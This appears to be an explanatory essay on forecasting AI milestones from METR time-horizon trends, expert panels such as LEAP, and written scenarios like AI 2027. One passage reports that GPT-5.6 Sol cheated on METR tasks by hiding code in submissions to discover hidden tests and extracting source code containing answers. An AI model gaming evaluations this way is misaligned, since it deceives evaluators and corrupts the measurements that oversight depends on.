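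In February METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, which it later corrected to about 12. By March Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess for December was a horizon of more than 100 hours, if it could be measured. To get there from 12 hours in February, the horizon would have to double roughly every three and a half months, as it did in 2025. She concluded that she should have relied on the trend from the previous year instead of the previous seven.

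This is sensible when growth has sped up, but a short window contains few models, and the estimate for each is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. At the low end, it was no better than Opus 4.5. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than 14 months of growth even at a four-month doubling time. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore have been a statistical artefact.

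Forecasters also can't tell from the trend when it will end. METR compared several curves in 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a specific date. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it had seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like steady doubling, and small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

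According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. They found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though they were very unsure of that share. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about two months.

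METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), the blogger Zvi notes that the public models alone could be explained by one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. The unreleased models rule out that explanation. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. A forecaster could reasonably use this evidence to give some weight to doubling times below four months, but it is too narrow to replace the longer trend.

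### From a trend to a date

Suppose the milestone is that an agent builds a booking website that satisfies a local history society in at least 80% of attempts. A freelance programmer new to the society would need 40 hours to build it. The longest 80% horizon reported by May 2026 was 3.1 hours.

If agents did as well on real jobs as on METR's tasks, the horizon would have to grow from 3.1 hours to 40. A real job may be harder than a test task of the same length, though, so the calculation needs a *gap factor*, the number of times longer than the job an agent's measured horizon must be before the agent can handle it. With a gap factor of 4, the horizon has to reach 160 hours. The time this takes is

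months = doubling time × log2(gap factor × task length ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings still needed. For a gap factor of 1 it is log2(40 ÷ 3.1), or 3.7 doublings. A gap factor of 4 adds exactly two more. Counting from May 2026, the results are:

| Gap factor (assumed) | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 months (August 2027) | 26 months (July 2028) |
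| 4 | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |

Both gap factors are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works, and nobody has measured either for this kind of job. The current horizon affects the dates less than the gap factors do. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, and starting from four hours instead of 3.1 would bring the dates forward by six to eleven weeks.

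To go from these four dates to a probability, the forecaster can choose a deadline and work out the largest gap factor at which the agent would still meet it. The end of 2028, for example, is 32 months after May 2026. A four-month doubling time allows eight doublings in that period, enough for any gap factor up to about 20. A seven-month doubling time allows 4.6, enough only for gap factors up to 1.8.

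Suppose the forecaster thinks the gap factor is equally likely to be above or below 4, with a 10% chance that it is below 1 and a 10% chance that it is above 16. If those beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the gap factor has a 93% chance of being below 20 and a 24% chance of being below 1.8. A forecaster who finds the two doubling times equally likely would average the two probabilities and get 58% for the end of 2028. The same method gives 18% for the end of 2027.

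These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If the forecaster's median gap factor were 32 instead of 4, with the same relative spread, the 58% would fall to 17%. The calculation also assumes that one of the two growth rates will continue. A forecaster who sees a 15% chance that progress will slow enough to miss the deadline should multiply 58% by 0.85, which gives about 50%. This is still only the probability that a model will have the ability by then, not that a history society will have tested it.

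### Estimating the gap factor

Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR bases a task's length on how long it takes someone new to it, such as a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time, and Naam mentions estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold. The 40 hours in the example are a newcomer's hours, so they match METR's measure. If the society's own programmer had supplied the estimate, the forecaster would have to convert it to a newcomer's hours or use a larger gap factor.

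Another part of the gap comes from the kind of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If agents had an 80% horizon of three hours in programming and six minutes in another field, a forecaster applying the programming trend to that field would need a gap factor of 30. A trend measured in the field itself would be better because it needs no conversion between fields.

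METR's tasks are also less messy than most real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry a penalty for a mistake. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

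A test of the same agent on clean and messy versions of the same work can be turned into a gap factor with the formula for the success curve:

gap factor = (odds on clean tasks ÷ odds on messy tasks)^(1/k)

METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks but produces acceptable work on only 30%. Its odds of success fall from 1.5 to 0.43, a factor of 3.5. The gap factor is between 8 and 9 with the k of 0.58 calculated for Opus 4.5, and between 4 and 5 with GPT-5's steeper curve, where k is about 0.8. The same drop in success therefore makes the gap look larger when the curve is flatter.

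Records of real work are more direct evidence. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks to calculate that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He found that the horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A gap factor of 33 would move the forecast date for the booking website to April 2029 if horizons double every four months, or to June 2031 if they double every seven.

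Those gaps compare real work with predicted horizons, not measured ones, so any error in the prediction carries over into the gap. Some of the difference must also come from the unit, because the companies' researchers know their own projects. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests. The gap factor for a freelancer's job with a written brief should probably be smaller than 33.

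How fast a time horizon grows can depend heavily on the success rate used to define it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve through these two groups gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months, which is not far from the benchmark trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of more than a year and a half.

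This calculation is rough, since each curve is drawn from two points and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. But it could explain why Naam, who looks at 80% success, sees real progress falling ever further behind the forecasts, even though success on tasks of several hours has at least doubled in seven months. Agents seem to have become much more likely to complete a long task without becoming much more reliable on short ones. If so, the gap factor is smaller and more stable for a milestone that needs one success than for a milestone that needs an 80% success rate.

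Greenblatt's estimates for programming, at 50% success, are lower still. They amount to a gap factor of two or three for ordinary work inside AI companies and about one-twentieth for large jobs that an agent can easily check. With a gap factor of one-twentieth, a 40-hour job needs a horizon of only two hours. The formula then gives a negative number of months, so agents should already be able to do the job.

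Success rates vary by kind of task even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building infrastructure. Some of these tasks may be shorter than others, but a forecaster who can find success rates for work like the milestone should still use them instead of any company-wide average.

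For some work, no gap factor makes sense. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Applying a gap factor means treating a difficult job as a longer version of an easy one, so an agent that fails at it should at least manage a shorter job of the same kind. But if an agent can't judge which test would be useful, giving it a smaller test to design may not help.

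### Tasks with many necessary parts

A milestone without partial credit is missed if any necessary part fails. If the parts are independent, their success rates multiply. For example, an agent planning a children's party might have to handle the invitation, the replies, the food, the cake and the decorations. If it has a 90% chance of getting each right, it has a 59% chance of getting all five right. For ten parts at 80% each, the chance is 11%. To reach 80% over ten parts, the agent needs nearly 98% on each.

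METR's data show that an agent's failures are not fully independent. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks than a constant error rate would predict, and less often on very long ones. This may be because failures depend more on the task than on luck, as they did for GPT-5, which either always succeeded or always failed at many tasks.

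Multiplying an agent's average success rates on the parts of a project can give an estimate that is too low or too high. If the same customers' requests are easy for the agent throughout the project, its chance of finishing is higher than the product. But the chance is zero if the project includes a part of a kind the agent never manages, such as persuading a reluctant caterer, however well it does on the rest.

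Checking for and retrying failed parts changes the chance of success more than anything else. Suppose the agent in the ten-part example can recognise a failed part and try it once more, again with an 80% chance of success. Each part then succeeds 96% of the time, and the whole job succeeds 66% of the time instead of 11%. This is one reason agents can do so much better at writing a compiler than at planning a party, where there may not be time to make a second cake.

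The same arithmetic can be used to work out when dividing a job helps. If the 40-hour website splits cleanly into five eight-hour parts, the agent needs a horizon of only eight hours per part, which is 2.3 fewer doublings. But to finish all five with 80% reliability, it has to succeed on each about 96% of the time. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, that extra reliability requires about four doublings, so dividing the job would make the milestone later. If the agent can detect a failure and retry once, it needs only 79% reliability on each part, and dividing the job saves nearly all of the 2.3 doublings. With no other gap and a four-month doubling time, the milestone is then about five and a half months away instead of 15.

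### Where the measurements run out

Very little of METR's evidence is about tasks as long as 40 hours. The set it introduced in January 2026 had only 19 tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four in all six attempts. When a model can do nearly every task, it fails too rarely to show where its limit lies. METR called the set nearly saturated in its progress report for February, and METR (2026) said it needed still longer tasks. Since May, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

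The lengths of these tasks are uncertain too. In the original study, people had done 148 of the 169 tasks, but only five of the 19 longest tasks in the newer set have measured human times, and the other 14 have only estimates. If those estimates are twice the true time, a model that can do the tasks will appear to be one doubling ahead of where it is, and the forecast date will be four to seven months too early.

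Cheating has made the measurements even harder. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. In one task, Sol concealed code in its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests were, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as failures. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a low-budget competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

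METR's newest update is from 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Longer tasks should make the upper end of the trend more reliable, but they also change what is being averaged, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the difference between an old horizon and a new one as progress.

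For longer tasks, one person's working time is a poor measure of difficulty when many people could share the work. METR tries to exclude such tasks. Cotra's example is counting the mentions of a horse in *Anna Karenina*, which might take one reader ten hours but would take 300 readers with a page each about a minute. Her colleague Tom Cunningham therefore suggested measuring how long a large team would take. For METR's older tasks, a team's time and one person's time were nearly the same. For a job of several months they could be very different, and an agent that can do every part might suddenly appear to have an enormous horizon.

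Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not be equal steps in ability, even if the task times are accurate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were both just below 30 minutes, where a small difference in success rates can change the estimate a lot.

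The ECI doesn't solve this problem. Its S-shaped curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, but nobody has shown that the two require equal progress. The choice of scale also affects how large a gain looks. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress combined when measured in hours, but it was a little more than one doubling. The date formula works in doublings, so it assumes that going from 20 hours to 40 will take as long as going from ten minutes to 20 did. There is hardly any data yet to test that assumption for the longest tasks.

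## Using judgement: experts, panels and written scenarios

Forecasters can only extend a trend that somebody has measured, and nobody has tracked how well agents organise weddings. Even a measured trend may not answer the whole question. Time horizons, for example, may help forecasters estimate when agents will manage a month-long research project, but not how much faster AI would improve once they could. In such cases, forecasters have to rely on people's judgement, which depends heavily on who is asked and the exact question.

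### Getting useful answers

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts with experience of AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Then they asked everyone to assume that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Assuming success on day-long tasks gave the participants little new information, because many of them already expected it by 2027. Asking a question with and without an assumed test result is a good way to find out which measurements would change people's minds.

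The participants disagreed much more about the consequences. For four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5% and the experts' were above 18%. Assuming a threefold acceleration did not close the gap. The written reasons help to explain this by showing that the two groups disagreed about what the acceleration meant as well as about energy. The experts generally took it to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that and doubted that it would change energy use so quickly.

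Asking for the same belief in two ways can reveal a misunderstanding. Someone who expects an agent to organise a wedding by mid-2028, but gives it only a 30% chance of doing so by the end of 2028, has probably misread one of the questions.

Forecasters should also give percentiles instead of a single best guess. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked a large panel what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's central forecast was 18%, and the median answers for the 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. That range reflects how unsure individual experts were. The experts also disagreed with each other by about as much, with a quarter giving central forecasts of 9% or less and a quarter giving 30%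 or more. Across all the questions that asked for percentiles, individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation. For a yes-or-no milestone, forecasters can express their uncertainty by giving a probability for each of several deadlines.

The usual way to combine many answers is to take the median. If five people put the probability of a milestone at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the average is 25%, but the median is 10%, and it stays there if the last person switches to 99%. Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median performs well in many settings. But it can't remove an error that most of the group shares, and it depends on who takes part. If the forecasts of METR's two groups for an extreme event had not overlapped, the joint median of the 18 people would have fallen within the superforecasters' range. Adding three more experts would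 have moved it into the experts' range, possibly making it dozens of times higher.

### One superforecaster's procedure

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who worked on the panel study, goes through two of his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The first covers the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030.

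Mayland began with the definitions. The question counted only cars at "Level 4" or above on an engineering body's scale of automation, so he checked whether that body often changed its levels. Next he looked at the base rate, the starting figure before considering the specifics of the case. The institute had estimated that driverless cars provided 0.27% of trips at the end of 2024, using numbers that the driverless-taxi company Waymo publishes. He checked the arithmetic, then asked whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would publish similar numbers, since somebody would have to repeat the calculation at the deadline.

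Next he looked at how other technologies had spread. Many start slowly, then rise steeply and level off, and he judged that driverless taxis were near the beginning of the steep part. Waymo's figures and an analysis by Goldman Sachs suggested that trips were doubling every year. Finally he did a *pre-mortem*, which means imagining that the forecast has failed and working out why. The forecast could be too low if regulators were relaxed and Tesla turned many existing cars into driverless taxis at once. It could be too high if an accident led to a backlash, because a single year without growth would halve the final figure.

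His medians were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. These match yearly doubling from 0.27% (0.27 × 2³ and 0.27 × 2⁶), so his thinking after that step did not change his central forecast. The panel's median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which would require the figure to triple every year. Mayland suspects that the experts expected driverless cars to spread as fast as AI improves, and gave too little weight to manufacturing and to regulations that differ from city to city.

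Mayland relied almost entirely on judgement for his second forecast, about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which people have solved one. A solution counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, which its rules allow no sooner than two years after publication. A proof published in the autumn of 2026 could therefore not count before the autumn of 2028. This definition let him put the probability for 2027 at 2% without having to decide how good AI would be at mathematics.

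For 2030, Mayland said 40%. He roughly estimated that the seven problems have been around for about 100 years each, which gives one solution in 700 problem-years. At that rate, the chance that one of the other six would be solved in the five and a half years to the end of 2030 is about 5%. The rest of his 40% comes from his view of AI. The biggest influence on that view was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide how far to trust an executive talking about his own company. The panel's experts and superforecasters both had medians of about 20%, and he wondered whether they had missed the remark or had given more weight to the two-year rule. His procedure seems much better at ruling out a date than at choosing between 20% and 40%.

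### How the LEAP panel works

Both questions came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a two-year grant of $1,071,000 to set it up. The first three monthly surveys included 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public to compare the groups.

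The panel's experts were chosen for their prominence, for example by taking the most cited authors and the research staff of well-known policy institutes. Of the roughly 4,000 people listed in the four main categories, 280 completed a survey. Respondents were twice as likely as invitees to have ties to effective altruism (28% against 14%), a movement in which concern about AI is common, and less likely to work at leading AI companies (8% against 18%). Murphy and colleagues gave the over-represented groups less weight, which hardly changed the results, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as a greater interest in bold predictions.

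Each survey has five or six questions. Participants see background information, past figures where they exist, and the rules the Forecasting Research Institute will use to settle each question. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. The institute plans to repeat some questions every year, which lets it see whether the same people change their minds. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first repeat, a question on AI's effect on society by 2040.

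Experts receive $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and there are extra prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued reasons. For probabilities the institute uses the Brier score. For percentiles it uses a score that penalises the two kinds of error differently. If someone names f as their q-th quantile (q is 0.25 for the 25th percentile) and the true value turns out to be x, the penalty is

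q × (x − f) if x is above f, and (1 − q) × (f − x) if x is below f

A forecaster whose 25th percentile is 9% gets a penalty of 2.5 if the outcome is 19%, ten points higher, but 3.75 if it is 4%, only five points lower. If f is the forecast and q is the percentile written as a fraction (here 0.25), a small increase in f raises the penalty at a rate of 1 − q when the outcome is below f, and lowers it at a rate of q when the outcome is above. These effects balance on average when the probability of an outcome below f is q, so people do best on average by giving their real percentiles. Witkowski (2021) traces scoring rules with this property to meteorologists in the 1950s. But a large prize for the top few can weaken the incentive to be honest. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely may have a better chance of coming first by announcing 100%.

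Forecasts can only be scored against an answer. Some LEAP questions have an answer that almost anybody would accept, such as the best score on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. The median expert expected that score to be 75% by the end of 2030, which looks far too low after Astra's results. Other LEAP questions, including the one newspapers were most likely to quote, have no answer that would be so widely accepted.

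### A question that no fact can settle

LEAP's first survey described three possible scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can book a family holiday well. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and can draft novels that publishers would accept with normal editing. In the "rapid" scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and a single agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

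Reality is unlikely to match any of these descriptions in every detail, and in 2030 reasonable people may disagree about which is closest. The institute therefore plans to settle the question by a vote of its panel in December 2030. Survey participants predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each description. Their average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

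In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented these as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. The press repeated this, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* described the result as the odds that experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

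Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and another writer there, titotal, worked out what it does to the numbers. A simplified version of titotal's example has only two outcomes, rapid and not rapid. Imagine an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to vote "rapid" even if it doesn't. The share of votes she should expect is

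0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Her belief is 23%, but her best answer is 36% under the squared-error scoring that titotal says the institute used. If the penalty were the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

The calculation also works backwards. An expert who answers 23%, and has the same opinion of the panel, must believe that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. Another could answer 23% because he thinks the panel will be unanimous and correct, in which case he does give rapid progress a 23% chance. A third might be sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panelists will exaggerate it. Readers can't tell from the published average which of these beliefs the experts held.

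It is also unclear whether participants answered the question as written. The full text was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, has said that he misread it. According to titotal, the researchers also mixed up three versions of the question: they asked participants for a share of votes, described the probability of the panel's choice in a footnote to the report, and gave the probability of rapid progress in the main text.

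The institute's researchers defended the design, saying that they want to measure who forecasts well and that nobody can score a private opinion about which scenario came true. One of them, Ezra Karger, added that even if a forecaster would say "rapid" whatever happens, it is still useful to know what he thinks his colleagues will say. titotal replied that one number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI progress from his view of how the panel will choose. A prediction that half the panel will choose "rapid" could come from someone who sees a 50% chance of rapid progress, or from someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random.

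Karger also objected that this error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that. The institute then corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, which is accurate but not what many readers wanted to know.

The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other complaint, that the slow scenario already requires quite a lot of progress. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, but forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Anyone who expected less progress than that still had to choose "slow", the lowest option. The first version of the report nonetheless summarised the 28% as the chance that progress would stall close to its current level. Putting the slow scenario at the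 bottom of the scale may also have led participants to treat it as the least that could happen.

titotal suggests asking several questions instead. One asks for the expert's own probability of each scenario, which nobody can score. Another asks how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice, and a third asks what share of the panel would agree with the expert if progress were in fact rapid. Those two can be scored in 2030, and together the answers would show whether an expert doubts the technology or the panel. This costs participants more time, but only a few minutes, and it recovers the opinion that the survey was supposed to collect.

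### Scenarios as forecasts

Forecasters can also present their judgement as a story. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop until the end of 2027, with figures such as revenue and test scores. It follows an invented company called OpenBrain, whose systems go from fully automating programming to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, during 2027.

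The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) explains how to use a written scenario as a forecast. The writers describe a concrete path, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the writers estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario, and stretch or shrink the rest of the timeline to match. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October, so on this measure reality moved at a third of the predicted pace.

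Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% in mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on whether the comparison uses the project's model or a graph it originally published with an error.

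Overall, the AI Futures Project estimated that these quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, the progress predicted for the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take 32 months, and the events predicted for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the project moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

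The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The project averaged within categories and then across them, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project rejected this because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which it considers a less central sign of progress. That choice is reasonable, but stretching the timeline in the same way at 84% would have put the events forecast for 2027 between about May 2027 and July 2028, with the latest date a year earlier than at 65%. The method also assumes that one multiplier applies to everything still to come. If a scenario has AI speeding up its own development, real progress could run at 65% of the scenario's pace for two years and then fall much further behind, or catch up.

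In the scenario, the leading company has $55 billion in annual revenue at the end of 2026. A trajectory that matches the scenario's speed gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. Getting there by December from the 3.1 hours reported by May 2026 would take more than five doublings, one about every six weeks, so the actual time horizon will almost certainly be shorter than the scenario's at the end of the year.

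### Why descriptions get generous grades

The AI Futures Project judged most of the scenario's written descriptions to be on pace, even though the quantities were progressing at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. The world may have matched the descriptions more closely than the numbers, but descriptions also leave the grader more room for interpretation. For example, the scenario had programming agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The project did not find an especially large amount of such use, but still called the passage "fairly accurate" because people were using agents more autonomously. The SWE-bench prediction was a number, so a grader could not have excused its miss in this way.

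Some of the statements were also too easy to get right. The scenario described companies training models to follow a written specification, which the project admits was already happening when it published. Other statements had exceptions that made them hard to grade. The scenario said there would be no more chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but a footnote excluded incidents that users had provoked. When xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", the project couldn't decide whether this counted, because users had provoked it in part. One reader gave the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently" a B at best, because he had taken it to mean daily or weekly retraining on the news.

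The project did mark some of its forecasts as clearly wrong, including a numerical one. It had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the actual lead among the top American companies was more like zero to two months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted excitement about chatbots in 2023, training runs costing over $100 million, and a struggle over chip exports to China, though he expected the struggle in 2024 and it began in 2022. He also predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work for longer, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating copies. This prediction describes today's agents fairly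 well. He says he asked himself what the obvious next step would be at each stage, and that he was lucky with the exact years.

He was wrong about several other things. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He thought agents would come from training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but companies mostly used programming, mathematics and web research. His largest miss was expecting AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet until liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He told Collier that the effect of propaganda might be as large as he had said without anyone realising it, which makes this forecast hard to count as either a success or a failure.

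The same is true of a smaller prediction, "no self-driving cars", which Kokotajlo mentions as evidence that he didn't expect too much of AI in the physical world. Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, according to the background notes for LEAP's question. A grader could mark the prediction right because hardly anyone owns a driverless car, or wrong because a passenger in San Francisco could order one.

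A scenario with many details is almost certain to get at least one wrong. Kokotajlo accepts this and recommends writing scenarios in addition to ordinary forecasts. Writing out each step can show that an outcome is more or less plausible than it seemed, and it can raise new questions. He gives the example of how chatbots would come to talk about themselves, which he considered only because his story had reached that point.

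His record is impressive, but people are more likely to revisit a 2021 scenario that proved accurate than one that didn't. A fairer test would have outsiders grade several scenarios from the same year without knowing who wrote them. Each statement would come with a note on what would make it false. The graders would give no credit for a correct prediction that appeared in every scenario, such as that agents would be impressive but unreliable.

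## Deciding whether a milestone has been reached

Forecasters often have to score their own forecasts because nobody else does. Ajeya Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026 are unusually well documented. She published the wording on 14 January and scored all ten on 13 August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), giving a reason for each verdict. No later scoring seems to have appeared. Her forecast for METR's time horizon, which she revised in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, was not one of the ten.

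In each of her five areas, she gave the easier task about an 80% chance of being achieved by the end of the year and the harder one about 20%.

| Task | Chance | Status on 13 August | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play *Pokémon* or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Reached | Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, and Fable finished *FireRed* in June |
| Win at the card game *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as a top player | 20% | Not reached | Agents won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with a scaffold built for the game |
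| Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear | No documented case |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not reached | No known case, although people would pay for it |
| Make a coherent four-minute video with two characters from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Close | Companies seem to offer this, but the best examples were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that Cotra can't easily tell from a festival entry | 20% | Not reached | No example, though one by December wouldn't greatly surprise her |
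| Make a two-hour visual novel (a simple story game) as good as the worst ones that sell | 80% | Probably reached | Several games on sale claim to be almost entirely AI-made |
| Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, that matches or beats a game she admires | 20% | Not reached | Both of her AI graders agreed |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Reached | Several systems got full marks |
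| Write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish | 20% | Ambiguous | Agents settled more than a dozen open questions, but perhaps could not write the papers |

The olympiad forecast was the easiest to settle. The exam took place in Shanghai in July, and several systems scored 42 out of 42. Cotra hadn't specified which problem would count as the hardest, saying only that it is usually the sixth, but this didn't matter because a perfect score requires solving every problem.

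### Why the other verdicts were difficult

Cotra counted the *Pokémon* task as reached, although nobody had measured how long a ten-year-old would take. Opus 4.7 took months and about 112,000 steps to finish its game. Fable took about 50 hours, which she thought was close to what a child would need. She thought the fairest comparison was of how much computing each used. By her estimates, a child's brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a leading model does perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ for each token, so she concluded that the model learned the game more efficiently. The model would have to process 2,500 tokens a second to match the child's brain, so her conclusion is plausible if those estimates are right. But estimates for the brain are very rough, and the January wording didn't mention computing.

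In January Cotra listed tasks that models would "be able to do", so the lack of a documented party doesn't settle whether her forecast about the party was right. She judged the visual novel by ability. She suspected that most of the games on sale had involved more human work than one paragraph of instructions, but she thought a good scaffold could probably produce one that met her strict criteria. If she had been as generous about the party, she might have counted that too.

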